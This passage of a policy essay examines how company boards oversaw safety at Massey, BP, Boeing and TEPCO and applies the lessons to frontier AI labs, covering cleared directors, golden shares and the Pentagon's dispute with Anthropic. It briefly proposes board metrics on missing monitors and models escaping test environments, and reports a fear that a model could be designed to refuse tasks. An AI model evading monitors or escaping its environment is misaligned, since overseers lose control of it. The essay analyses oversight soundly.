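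On April 5, 2010, an explosion at Massey's Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Investigators appointed by the governor blamed failures in three basic protections: the ventilation did not clear methane, workers had not spread enough crushed limestone to keep coal dust from igniting, and water sprays on the mining equipment did not work. Inspectors had cited the mine over its ventilation plan every month in 2009.

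Most of Massey's directors were independent. The lead independent director, Bobby Inman, had held senior posts in the US Navy and US intelligence and did not depend on Blankenship for his career. But he agreed with Blankenship that the federal mine safety agency favored unions and was singling out Massey's non-union mines. Directors can be financially independent and still share the chief executive's view of the critics. This is a danger at an AI lab too, where a director might come to believe that outsiders who raise alarms do not understand the technology.

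The directors used their power only after the deaths. By the autumn of 2010 a growing number of them wanted Blankenship to leave, and he left in December, though they could legally have replaced him two years earlier. They then agreed to sell Massey to Alpha Natural Resources, a company with a better safety record.

An earlier attempt to change the board from within had failed. The federal ruling *Mercier et al v. Blankenship et al* (Faber, 2009) recounts a stockholder's allegations about the attempt. In 2006 an investment firm that wanted Blankenship removed, mainly over Massey's financial performance and his pay, won two board seats. Two days after its nominees took office, the board expanded to add another director. The two nominees resigned after a year, publicly criticizing Massey's leadership. If the account is accurate, the majority weakened the minority's position simply by enlarging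 the board.

In return for the new committee and other reforms, the settlement also released the directors from claims about their conduct up to May 20, 2008. The stockholder in Faber's case could therefore rely only on later events, and the judge dismissed his suit in September 2009, about six months before the explosion. After the explosion, other stockholders sued, alleging that the directors had breached their duty to monitor safety. A Delaware court dismissed those claims in 2017 because the stockholders had lost the right to bring them when Massey was sold, according to Potter Anderson's *In re Massey Energy Co. Derivative and Class Action Litig* (2017).

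Settlements of this kind can serve the public poorly. The stockholders give up a claim that might have worried the directors in exchange for a committee whose work they cannot observe. According to Harvard's Belfer Center, stockholders alleged after the Gulf spill that BP's directors had failed to carry out governance changes promised in an earlier settlement over a spill in Alaska. A better settlement would let a court or an independent monitor check the committee's work for several years, and would restore the old claims if the company did not comply.

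### Boeing and TEPCO

Boeing's board created a safety committee after two 737 MAX airliners crashed. Stockholders sued the directors for neglecting safety, and the case settled. In 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, came off a 737 MAX in flight.

The crashes involved flight-control software, while the door plug failure was an assembly problem. As at BP, the second failure came from a different part of the business. A board committee can insist that engineers report design concerns and still know little about whether factory workers have fitted every bolt. But one assembly failure does not show that the committee achieved nothing on design.

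Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) is the closest case to a frontier AI lab with state-appointed directors. Japan's government took control of the company after the Fukushima accident. Outside directors joined the board, and a reform committee oversaw changes to the nuclear business. Even so, serious security failures came to light at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, another TEPCO nuclear plant, and Japan's nuclear regulator barred the company from operating it.

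The government could choose TEPCO's leaders, which is far more power than one or two board seats would give a government over an AI lab. But control of the board did not ensure that guards and equipment at one plant worked properly, and a regulator had to stop the company. The government also had a conflict of interest, because an idle nuclear plant costs its owner money and earns none. A stake in OpenAI would create the same kind of conflict. A government that took one would still need a separate body with the power to halt dangerous work.

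The TEPCO case is strong evidence against relying on state control alone, since the owner, the outside directors and the reform committee all missed a failure in something as basic as site security. It does not show whether outside directors improved TEPCO in other ways.

### What boards changed and what outsiders changed

Boards and public authorities have different powers, and both failed in these accidents. A board can replace the chief executive, change bonuses and decide what managers must report, but in these cases boards usually did so after people had died. Transocean, for example, raised the weight of safety in its bonuses to 30 percent by 2014 and began to count fires, explosions and uncontrolled releases.

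Regulators can order a company to stop work. In 2009, federal inspectors issued 48 withdrawal orders, which require miners to leave a dangerous area, at Massey's Upper Big Branch mine. That was nearly 19 times the national rate for that type of order. The mine kept operating between orders, and the same kinds of violations recurred. The inspectors could see the hazards and interrupt the work, but they could not choose a chief executive who would take the hazards seriously, as Massey's board could have.

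Six years after Deepwater Horizon, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2016) warned that the changes made to offshore rules since the accident did not put enough responsibility on companies or give the regulator enough power to act before an accident. The agency had also asked the offshore regulator to write guidance for company boards. The regulator declined because it did not think it had the legal authority, so the agency wrote the guidance itself.

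The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's voluntary *CSB Best Practice Guidance for Corporate Boards of Directors and Executives* recommends much more than having a committee. Under the guidance, at least one director should have the education and experience to assess process safety information, and one should champion process safety and raise it at every meeting. The board should also receive monthly briefings, hold quarterly reviews, visit sites and get real-time updates on incidents.

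Frontier AI labs would meet some of this. Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano give OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee technical expertise, although neither votes on the operating company's board. In October, the chief executive was the only member of Anthropic's board with a background in AI safety. That might satisfy the guidance, which does not require the expert to be independent. But after Texas City, the agency asked BP for a non-executive with expertise in the company's main hazard, and Anthropic's board would not have met that request. Real-time updates would be new for both labs, as far as the public record shows. They might have let OpenAI's committee step in before testing resumed in July.

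California went beyond guidance with AB 1054, a law passed after wildfires linked to the equipment of the utility PG&E. It ties benefits for electric utilities to several conditions, including having a board safety committee. This gives investors a financial reason to want the committee, so directors who care about safety do not have to argue for it alone. A state could do something similar for AI labs, perhaps by offering limited legal protections to those with a qualified committee. But Transocean and Pike River had committees too, and a lab could collect the benefit for one that rarely met. The conditions would therefore have to cover expertise, regular meetings and access to information, and someone outside the company would have to check that they were met.

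In the US nuclear industry, companies also press each other on safety. Their peer body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), assesses how well members run their plants and takes its concerns to their chief executives and boards. Blankenship could dismiss federal inspectors as ignorant and biased, but a nuclear executive would find it harder to say that about people who run the same kind of plant. Other operators have their own reason to press a careless one, because a serious accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. Peer assessments also give directors a comparison that their company's own managers cannot easily supply.

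INPO supplements government regulation, including federal inspectors stationed at plants, so its record doesn't show what a peer body would achieve alone. AI labs would also find the arrangement harder to copy, because a frank account of how a lab trains and tests its best model could help a rival, whereas nuclear operators can discuss pump maintenance without revealing much of commercial value. But the labs share the fear that one company's accident will bring severe rules for everyone, which may be enough to get them to compare incident reports and security practices.

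### Why successes are hard to count

The four companies in the first table are well known because something went wrong again. A company whose reformed board prevented an explosion would not appear in the table, and its directors might never know they had prevented one. Official inquiries do not always examine what boards did. The Belfer Center criticized the national commission on the Gulf oil spill for ignoring the role of BP's board.

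One company's safety record is weak evidence of whether a board reform works. Suppose a company has a 5 percent chance of a disaster each year, and a reform either halves that risk or does nothing. The chance of ten years without a disaster is about 60 percent (0.95¹⁰) if the reform does nothing and about 78 percent (0.975¹⁰) if it halves the risk. Someone who initially gave the reform a 50 percent chance of working should raise that to only about 56 percent after ten years without a disaster.

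A disaster is also weaker evidence against a reform than it seems. The chance of at least one disaster in the ten years is about 40 percent if the reform does nothing and 22 percent if it halves the risk. Someone who was 50 percent confident that the reform halves the risk should therefore be about 36 percent confident after a disaster. Deepwater Horizon alone should not persuade anyone that BP's reforms were worthless. What directors knew and did is better evidence, and it makes Massey's case more damning than BP's.

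With 40 similar companies, the effect would be visible, since they would have about 20 disasters over ten years without an effective reform and about 10 with one. Six AI labs over the same period would have about three without it and one and a half with it, a difference too small to tell from luck. Anyone testing whether public-interest directors make AI labs safer will have to study near misses and particular decisions, because waiting for disasters would take too long and cause too much harm.

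### Hazards that a director can measure

Oil and mining companies can measure many of their hazards before an accident. After the Upper Big Branch explosion, federal officials tested 1,803 samples of dust from the mine and found that about 79 percent did not comply with the rules. A director who had asked for such tests a year earlier could have understood the result without knowing how to run a mine. Overdue inspections, failed alarms and the time a drilling crew takes to respond to a surge in the well also warn of trouble and have a fairly clear meaning.

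Directors have fewer measures of this kind for the most serious AI risks. A methane sensor gives the same reading whoever is watching, and engineers know roughly what concentration of methane in air is explosive. Tests of AI models often lack both advantages. A refinery's hazards also stay the same from year to year, whereas a new model can have abilities its developers have never had to control.

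Some parts of AI safety are as easy to count as overdue inspections. A lab can tell its directors what share of its risky tests ran with working monitors, how often models got out of their test environments, how long staff took to pause a run after a severe alert, and how many promised fixes are late. OpenAI's missing monitors before the Hugging Face breach would have shown up in the first figure. The directors would need the numbers for each team or type of test, because an average can hide the worst site, as it did at BP.

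Public-interest directors would also need to avoid the mistake BP and Transocean made when they treated low injury rates as a sign that major accidents were unlikely. Reducing the number of offensive or inaccurate answers a chatbot gives is worthwhile, but it reveals little about whether an unreleased model could break into another company's servers. Figures on these everyday errors are likely to be the most plentiful and to improve the fastest, so a bonus plan or board report based on them could show a record year for safety while the risk of a major accident grew.

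## What could a director with a security clearance see and share?

Some of the most useful evidence about a model's dangers belongs to the government. Since 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after US nuclear weapons, has tested Anthropic's Claude models for knowledge that could help someone build one. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US code-breaking and eavesdropping agency, examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. A director voting on such a model would want to know why, but the answer may be classified.

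### Clearance and need-to-know

A security clearance is the government's finding that it can trust a person with classified information up to the Confidential, Secret or Top Secret level. Some subjects, such as nuclear weapon design, have further restrictions. An agency or a cleared company has to sponsor each applicant. Investigators then look into matters such as the applicant's debts, foreign contacts and criminal record. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Pentagon, runs this process for most contractors' staff.

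A clearance does not entitle its holder to read everything classified at that level. The holder must also have a "need-to-know", meaning that whoever controls the information has decided that this person requires it for an official task. An agency could refuse to show a test report to a director with a Top Secret clearance because approving a commercial product isn't government work. The law or contract that created a state-appointed director's seat would therefore have to make safety oversight an official task.

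Companies cannot classify their own secrets. Under 32 CFR Part 117, the federal rules for contractors that handle classified information, only a government official with written authority can make an original classification decision. A lab's own test of whether a model can help design a pathogen is therefore normally unclassified, even if the result is alarming, and every director can read it.

Government testers may compare a model's answers with secrets, such as a weapon design or an unfixed flaw in military software. Even reporting that the model got a particular step right can reveal that step.

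### One cleared director of seven

Suppose that before a board of seven votes on whether to release a model, government testers tell the only director with a clearance that the model can supply a missing step in making a biological weapon. The finding is Secret, so sharing it with the other six would be a crime, as Verstein (2018) points out in *The Corporate Governance of National Security*. Even confirming that a classified finding exists might break the rules.

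She can still vote no, but her vote alone is unlikely to block the release. If each of her colleagues votes yes with probability 0.8, as in the earlier calculation, the release gets the four votes it needs about 90 percent of the time. If she could explain the finding, and this cut each colleague's chance of voting yes to 0.3, the release would pass only about 7 percent of the time.

A cleared director's colleagues might learn something from her vote against a release, even if she doesn't explain it. Suppose they think there is a 10 percent chance that a serious classified finding exists. They expect her to vote no 90 percent of the time if it does and 10 percent of the time if it doesn't. Her no vote should then raise their estimate from 10 to 50 percent. But if she also opposes half of the releases for which there is no such finding, it should raise their estimate to only about 17 percent.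 She therefore has a reason to object less often to those releases, which conflicts with her job of raising objections.

She could also ask for more unclassified testing in biology and hope that the lab finds the problem itself. This would often be her best option, although a very specific request could reveal the secret.

### Informing the other directors

One remedy is to give a committee of directors security clearances. Suppose two more directors are cleared and learn of the finding, so that each now votes for the release with probability 0.3, while the other four directors don't know about it. The full board would still approve the release 63 percent of the time. The committee makes a large difference only if it has its own veto.

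| Who knows | Who decides | Chance of release |
|---|---|---|
| One director | Full board | 90% |
| Three directors | Full board | 63% |
| Three directors | Their committee must approve by majority | At most 9% |
| All seven directors | Full board | 7% |

Clearances can take months, so a lab would have to start the process long before its directors needed them. It would also have to plan for a director whose application fails.

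An unclassified summary is quicker. Directors usually need the testers' conclusion more than the method, and the testers could tell them in a few sentences that a model gives serious help with a biological weapon and that the present safeguards don't prevent it. Something similar has worked for engineers. In 2025 Anthropic said the nuclear agency had given it a list of warning signs, written so that the company's technical staff could use it to build a filter for dangerous conversations. A summary's weakness is that officials choose what goes into it. A cleared director could read the full report and tell her colleagues whether the summary was fair.

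The government could also tell the lab directly not to release the model. For a finding as grave as the one in this example, that seems right, provided officials have the legal power or the company agrees. It would be reckless to let the outcome depend on how six uninformed people vote. Summaries suit less clear-cut findings, where the board has to weigh a moderate risk against a model's benefits.

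### The boards of foreign-owned defense contractors

Hundreds of American companies that do classified work already have directors whom the government approved to protect its secrets. These companies have foreign owners or other foreign ties, and they must limit foreign influence to keep their clearances. DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements* describes the main ways to do this.

| Arrangement | Foreign owner's position | What happens to the board |
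|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | Cannot choose a director | No new directors |
| Security control agreement | Can choose a director but does not control the company | Cleared outside directors join the owner's representative |
| Special security agreement | Controls the company | Three cleared outside directors, one or two cleared officers, and one or two uncleared representatives of the owner |
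| Proxy agreement | Controls the company | Three cleared US citizens exercise nearly all the owner's voting rights |

Under a proxy agreement, the owner keeps a say over only a few matters, such as mergers, bankruptcy and the sale of the company's main assets. The proxy holders sit on the board and elect its other members.

The company proposes the outside directors and proxy holders, and the government approves them. They must be US citizens who live in the country, qualify for a clearance and have no previous involvement with the company or its foreign owner. Under official guidelines from DSS (2009), the agency that became DCSA, outside directors are expected to represent US national security interests.

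The cleared directors also form a permanent government security committee, except under a simple board resolution. The committee makes sure that the company protects classified information and that any violations are investigated and reported. The company's security officer works under the committee's authority, and managers need the chair's agreement to appoint or replace that officer. Government officials meet the committee at least once a year, and the chair sends them an annual report that must include every failure to comply.

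Verstein counted almost 400 companies with government-approved directors, who held a majority or all of the board seats at 87 percent of those companies. He found mixed results. The foreign owner's representatives may not learn classified facts, even those crucial to understanding the company's business risks. The approved directors are often retired admirals, generals and intelligence officials with little business experience, and one former senior officer could not use a laptop.

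Such directors are also hard to remove. A former senior official told Verstein that he knew of no removals in five years. *Navigating Foreign Ownership Mitigation in the Commercial Space Era*, by the lawyers Brower and Capito (2025), warns that a problematic outside director may complain to the government about improper control.

The arrangement can be expensive for owners too. In 1992 Thomson-CSF, a company mostly owned by the French state, agreed to pay $450 million for the missile business of the bankrupt LTV Corporation. It withdrew after the Pentagon pressed for a proxy agreement that would have left it with no directors of its own. The next best offer was $385 million.

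### What an AI lab could borrow

The security officer's position is the part most worth copying. A lab could require managers to get the agreement of the safety committee's chair before they appoint or replace the head of safety testing. This would give the committee a source of information that the chief executive could not easily silence, and nobody would need a clearance.

The rest of this arrangement fits AI labs less well. Government security committees exist to keep secrets from a foreign owner, so their members don't have to judge whether the product is dangerous. A contractor can also put its classified work in a separate subsidiary, but the model a lab worries about is usually the one it hopes to sell widely. The ban on previous involvement with the company would exclude some of the best-qualified people. For example, Paul Christiano could not have joined OpenAI's board because he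 used to work there.

The government can impose these conditions on contractors because they want to do classified work. A lab that didn't could refuse them. The Pentagon may soon apply similar checks more widely. According to DLA Piper's *DoD proposes major expansion of FOCI requirements to uncleared contractors* (2026), a rule proposed in May would cover unclassified defense contracts worth more than $5 million. But it would exempt commercial products and services, which may be most of what the labs sell to the Pentagon.

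Foreign directors and staff are a harder problem. Non-citizens generally cannot hold a clearance, though the government occasionally grants them limited access. An American director living abroad would also fail the residence test for outside directors. Contractors can use badges, escorts and separate work areas to keep foreign employees away from restricted information, but that is harder at frontier AI labs, which recruit researchers worldwide, and Google DeepMind is based in London. If a classified test found a dangerous ability in a model, the engineers best able to remove it might not be allowed to know what it was.

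### Who may hear about the code-breaking research?

A dispute that became public in December 2026 raises these questions. While testing unreleased models, researchers at two labs separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods.

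The NSA wanted more than that, and asked the two labs to pause their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team coordinating closely with the agency, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters story, adds that Google also paused and that the NSA is considering rules that would require clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry and give the agency a first look at significant findings. The labs' joint statement doesn't mention a pause, and VandeHei thought it was unclear whether all of them had agreed to one.

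None of these accounts mentions the labs' directors. Yet pausing research because its results could be dangerous is a safety decision, and one of Reuters' sources said Anthropic lost nearly two months to it. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee would have good reason to ask who agreed to a pause and on what evidence. It could not rely on Christiano to find out through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which received the labs' reports. He advises the center but is recused from its work on OpenAI.

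Whether a lab may tell its directors about a finding depends largely on whether the finding is classified. Under the presidential order that governs classification, the government can classify only information that it owns or controls, or that was produced by or for it. A flaw that a lab's own model found in published mathematics does not obviously qualify. If it doesn't, the company can probably brief any director under ordinary confidentiality rules. A joint team with the NSA could change that by bringing later findings under government control. One of Reuters' sources said some non-American cryptographers might lose access to their own work. A director briefed in October could likewise lose access to the subject in January.

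Most directors need to know how serious the weaknesses are, which models can find them, whether a customer could get a model to find them, and how long the government wants the research to stop. They do not need the mathematics. A one-page summary could give every director this information. The safety committee's chair and a technical adviser should see enough of the evidence to check the summary.

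OpenAI's Sam Altman said on a podcast that the government should decide "who sees what when." That is reasonable for the details of a code-breaking method. But if the government also decided who could know about a pause, officials would be choosing which directors could oversee one of the company's most important safety decisions.

### The power to take a clearance away

The executive branch grants clearances and can revoke them, and courts seldom interfere. The leading case is *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan lost his job at a submarine base after the Navy denied him a clearance. The Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the merits of that denial. It reasoned that nobody has a right to a clearance, and that courts are reluctant to second-guess the executive on national security unless Congress has specifically provided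 otherwise.

Contractors' employees normally receive written reasons and a chance to respond before they permanently lose a clearance. Since 2025 President Trump has bypassed such procedures for some of his critics and opponents. In March 2025 he ordered agencies to revoke the access of a group that included Kamala Harris, Hillary Clinton and Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers. In April he did the same to Chris Krebs, a former head of the federal cybersecurity agency who had defended the security of the 2020 election. That order also suspended the clearances of people at SentinelOne, the cybersecurity company where he worked. Krebs resigned a week later.

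The Krebs case is the more worrying for a company board because it shows that a president can put a whole company's access at risk over one person. Directors might well urge a colleague to step down to avoid losing government contracts.

Courts can still offer some protection. In December 2025 a federal judge temporarily blocked the revocation of Zaid's clearance, but the ruling still allowed the government to revoke it through its normal procedures. Zaid had waited nine months for the ruling, and a lab would have released several models in that time.

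A director who lost her clearance would normally keep her vote but could no longer read the government's tests. If the seat itself required a clearance, she would probably lose the seat too. The executive could also stall a new appointee's application without formally refusing it. This would weaken even a carefully protected appointment system. The Sanders bill, for example, stops the president from firing its commissioners at will, but if their directors needed clearances, the executive could still decide which of them were able to do the job.

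If a director's clearance were revoked, Congress could require written reasons and a fast independent review, and let her keep her access during the review unless there was evidence of a leak. *Egan* seems to allow such a law, though a president might challenge it as an intrusion on his constitutional powers. It would be simpler not to require a clearance for the seat. The board would then lose some information if her clearance were revoked, but she could still vote.

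### Secrets that leave with the director

A state-appointed director would also learn the company's secrets, including unreleased abilities, training methods and unfixed security holes. A background check may catch someone likely to sell these to a foreign power, but it doesn't protect against a director who passes them to the US government, the most likely recipient.

The government's interests can differ from the company's and the public's. The NSA protects American communications but also breaks into foreign ones, so some of its officials might prefer a newly discovered flaw to stay secret and unrepaired. Governments do ask companies for information about foreign systems. Verstein recounts how American agents persuaded Thomson-CSF, the same French company, to share sensitive information about the air defenses it had made for Iraq, which helped US forces in the 1991 Gulf War. An agency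 with its own appointee on a company's board might get such information without having to persuade the company.

Federal law makes it a crime for government employees to disclose, without authorization, trade secrets they learn in their work, but an outsider whom the government places on a board may not count as an employee. The company would have to rely mainly on the director's duty of loyalty and on a confidentiality agreement. It can also limit what the director could leak. No director needs a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, and few need the details of how staff trained it. The company could show the most sensitive papers only in a reading room and record who sees them.

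The agreement that creates the director's seat should list what she may tell the body that appointed her. The list should include safety violations and serious incidents, but not product plans or training methods. If the list is too narrow, it could keep her from reporting a danger that the drafters did not foresee. She should therefore be free to take any serious safety concern to a named regulator, even if she has to reveal a trade secret to explain it.

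## Could a government use its directors to control the lab?

A government director on a lab's board would have one vote and would owe loyalty to the company, so the seat alone would give the government little control. But the same government may also be the lab's customer and regulator, and the other directors would keep this in mind whenever its director spoke.

### From a seat to control

Early information is the easiest thing for a government to get from a board seat. Its director might learn from board papers that the lab planned to refuse a contract or sue an agency, and could warn the government in time for it to act first. The director would probably be breaching a duty, but the lab would have trouble proving it.

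A director can also put pressure on the chief executive. One director can't fire the chief executive alone, but can ask the board to consider it and find out which other directors are unhappy. Governments can also apply this pressure from outside the board. In August 2025 President Trump publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign. Tan met Trump and kept his job, and later that month Intel agreed to let the government take a stake in the company.

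A veto gives a government more power than either of these. A government can also put pressure on the company from outside the boardroom by canceling a contract, opening an investigation or holding up a release. In 2026 the US government reportedly delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6, although it owned no part of OpenAI and had nobody on its board.

Varying the earlier seven-director calculation helps separate the effect of government directors' votes from the effect of government threats. Suppose the government wants the board to approve something most directors oppose, such as dropping a limit on military use. Each ordinary director votes for it with probability 0.2, or 0.5 if the directors fear retaliation. The government's directors always vote for it, and approval needs four votes.

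| Government directors | Chance of approval without a threat | Chance of approval with a threat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 50% |
| 1 of 7 | 10% | 66% |
| 3 of 7 | 59% | 94% |
| 4 of 7 | 100% | 100% |

On these numbers, a government with no seat on the board would have much more influence by making threats than by taking a seat and making none. A government with a majority of the seats doesn't need to threaten anyone. The 0.5 is only a guess, and some directors would resist harder if a government threatened them.

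### The golden share at US Steel

A golden share gives its holder vetoes or appointment rights out of proportion to the money invested. Fortune (2025) traces the term to Britain in the 1980s, when Margaret Thatcher's government sold state-owned companies but wanted to keep a say in how they were run. The US government acquired a golden share in US Steel in June 2025, as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company for $14.1 billion.

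The share lets the president appoint one director. According to the Butler Eagle, a Pennsylvania newspaper, US Steel also needs his consent to cut its promised investment, close or idle plants, move production or jobs abroad, change its name or headquarters, or buy competing American businesses. The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government ‘Golden Share’* reports that these powers belong to Trump personally while he is in office and pass to the Commerce and Treasury departments afterwards.

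The administration first used the share within three months of getting it. In September 2025, US Steel told 800 workers at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, that it would stop production there in November but keep paying them. According to *Trump is already wielding his 'golden share' authority at U.S. Steel* (Paoli, 2025), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then phoned the chief executive, said he wouldn't allow the stoppage, and warned that Trump would use the golden share. The company reversed its decision within days.

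The government had no director at US Steel when Lutnick made that call. Two months later, in *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*, Trump (2025) gave the seat to David Shapiro, a lawyer at the Commerce Department. The same letter gave another Commerce official, William Kimmitt, the power to use the vetoes. Both men keep these roles for as long as they work for the government, unless Trump "direct[s] otherwise."

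US Steel had said the seat was for an "independent director," according to Weil's *Presidential Action Regarding Nippon Steel Establishes Two New Significant CFIUS Precedents*. Shapiro may well be independent of Nippon Steel, but not of the president. AIST's *U. S. Steel Announces its Board of Directors* (2025) lists seven directors before his appointment, so if nobody left he would have one vote in eight, which matters much less than Kimmitt's vetoes.

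The share also has slower effects. When US Steel negotiated with its union in the summer of 2026, labor experts thought the vetoes helped the union because the company had promised the government to protect certain jobs and investments. But they expected federal review of so many decisions to make US Steel slower to change its plans and perhaps less willing to raise pay. In Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026), the law professor Alvin Velazquez calls the share "a wild card" unless the president is consistently pro-union, in which case he says it would give the union significant leverage.

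A golden share in an AI lab would be just as unpredictable, and its wording could make the lab less safe. The vetoes at US Steel exist mainly to keep plants running. A similar veto at an AI lab could let the government block the lab from suspending a model or withdrawing it from a customer, which are steps a safety committee might want to take.

### Intel and China

The government became Intel's largest shareholder with an $8.9 billion stake, but the deal gave it no board seat. The government paid nothing for its US Steel share and got far more formal control, so the size of a stake is a poor guide to a government's power over a company.

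In China, a state-backed investor typically buys about 1 percent of a technology company's subsidiary and gains the right to appoint a director. These stakes are known as special management shares. In 2021 an investor owned by several state bodies bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed one of its three directors, an official who had worked in internet regulation. ByteDance has said the arrangement is a condition of its Chinese media licenses and has no effect on TikTok. Weibo and Alibaba have sold similar stakes in subsidiaries.

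ByteDance and Alibaba also develop some of China's leading AI models, so the Chinese state already has this kind of foothold at companies that build AI. But the known shares are in subsidiaries that handle news, video and other media, and they seem meant mainly to control content. It is less clear whether specialist developers such as DeepSeek have issued any such shares. Chinese authorities have less need for a director to oversee releases because they have required security assessments of many public chatbots since 2023.

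### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 shows how hard a government can press a lab without a seat on its board. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the dispute.

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and kill people without human control. In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon told the company to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses." Anthropic dropped most of them but kept these two prohibitions. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that lawmakers had written existing surveillance law without anticipating what AI could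 do with Americans' data.

On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might spy on or sabotage the military. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Lin pointed out that these threats contradict each other, because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

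Anthropic refused. On February 27, about an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth then barred defense contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. Anthropic's main Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, but the company presented evidence that the designation could cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government could therefore hurt Anthropic much more by driving away other customers than by withdrawing its own business.

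The Pentagon had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results.

| | California district court | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | August 27: for Anthropic on most claims | September 25: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| Main reason | The government was punishing Anthropic for criticizing it | The Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude |
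| Effect | Sets aside the designation under one law | Lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar it from defense work |

In the California case, the government had first justified the designation partly by claiming that Anthropic could secretly access its models after the Pentagon installed them. It later backed away from this claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust a company that had been so critical in the press. Judge Lin ruled that the government could choose another supplier but could not impose such broad penalties for criticism.

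The court in Washington deferred more to the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national security tasks, according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She had criticized Hegseth's decision at a hearing in May, Bloomberg Government reported in *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

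On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that had favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

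### What a president's director could have changed

A single director appointed by Trump could not have made Anthropic accept the Pentagon's terms. But the director might have learned how much revenue the company was willing to lose and whether the rest of the board supported its chief executive, Dario Amodei. With that information, the Pentagon could have chosen its deadline and threats more effectively. The board could have moved its discussions to a committee that excluded the director, but the director might already have heard a lot by then.

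A government director who knew how Anthropic supplied its models might also have helped by telling the Pentagon months earlier that the company had no secret way into them. But Judge Lin's findings suggest that this misunderstanding was not the main cause of the dispute. Personal ties to the president did not prevent the dispute. Chris Liddell, a former official in Trump's White House, joined Anthropic's board in the same month that Hegseth announced the designation.

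A golden share like the one at US Steel would have been more dangerous for Anthropic. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it found Claude unsuitable. If the share had let the government veto the withdrawal of a product from federal use, Anthropic might have lost that option.

If the government had held a majority of the board, it could have made the lab accept its demand or replaced Amodei with someone who would. The public would then have learned much less, because there would have been no refusal, lawsuit or 59-page court order. This is a serious problem for using directors to protect the public, because a lab under government control could drop a safety restriction without any visible dispute.

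### Who should decide how the military uses AI?

At the February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had other suppliers, which "would never hold any veto power" over it. This remark has a reasonable democratic argument behind it, which is that voters elect the president and Congress, but nobody outside Anthropic elects its executives or trustees. Thayer (2026) makes this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objects when a supplier of critical military AI reserves control over lawful uses of it.

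Anthropic partly agreed. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions." The company also had less control than the word "veto" suggests, because its restrictions were only contract terms. It had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't directly see how the Pentagon used Claude.

The democratic argument is strong about what the armed forces do. If AI becomes as powerful as the labs expect, it will be hard to justify letting a few people who choose their own successors set limits on an elected government. The argument is weaker for government control over what a lab builds or sells, because the Pentagon could have bought from a competitor. Congress could also decide by law whether the military may use AI for mass surveillance of Americans, and a public vote would have more democratic authority than a private instruction to a director.

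Some evidence now supports the fear of political capture. A federal judge has found that an administration used its national security powers to punish an AI lab for its opinions. The appeals court's ruling under a different law complicates that finding but does not negate it. An administration willing to punish a lab openly would probably also be willing to act through a director it could replace at any time.

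### Can the law protect the people who appoint directors?

This danger would be smaller if an independent commission chose the directors, as the Sanders bill proposes, and the president could not fire the commission's members at will. Eleven days after Sanders introduced the bill, the Supreme Court struck down the same protection in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) for members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law.

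Trump fired two FTC commissioners in 2025 because their service did not fit his administration's priorities. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he could. It reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so officials who use that power must be accountable to him, and he must be accountable to the voters. The decision overruled what remained of a 1935 precedent that had protected independent agencies.

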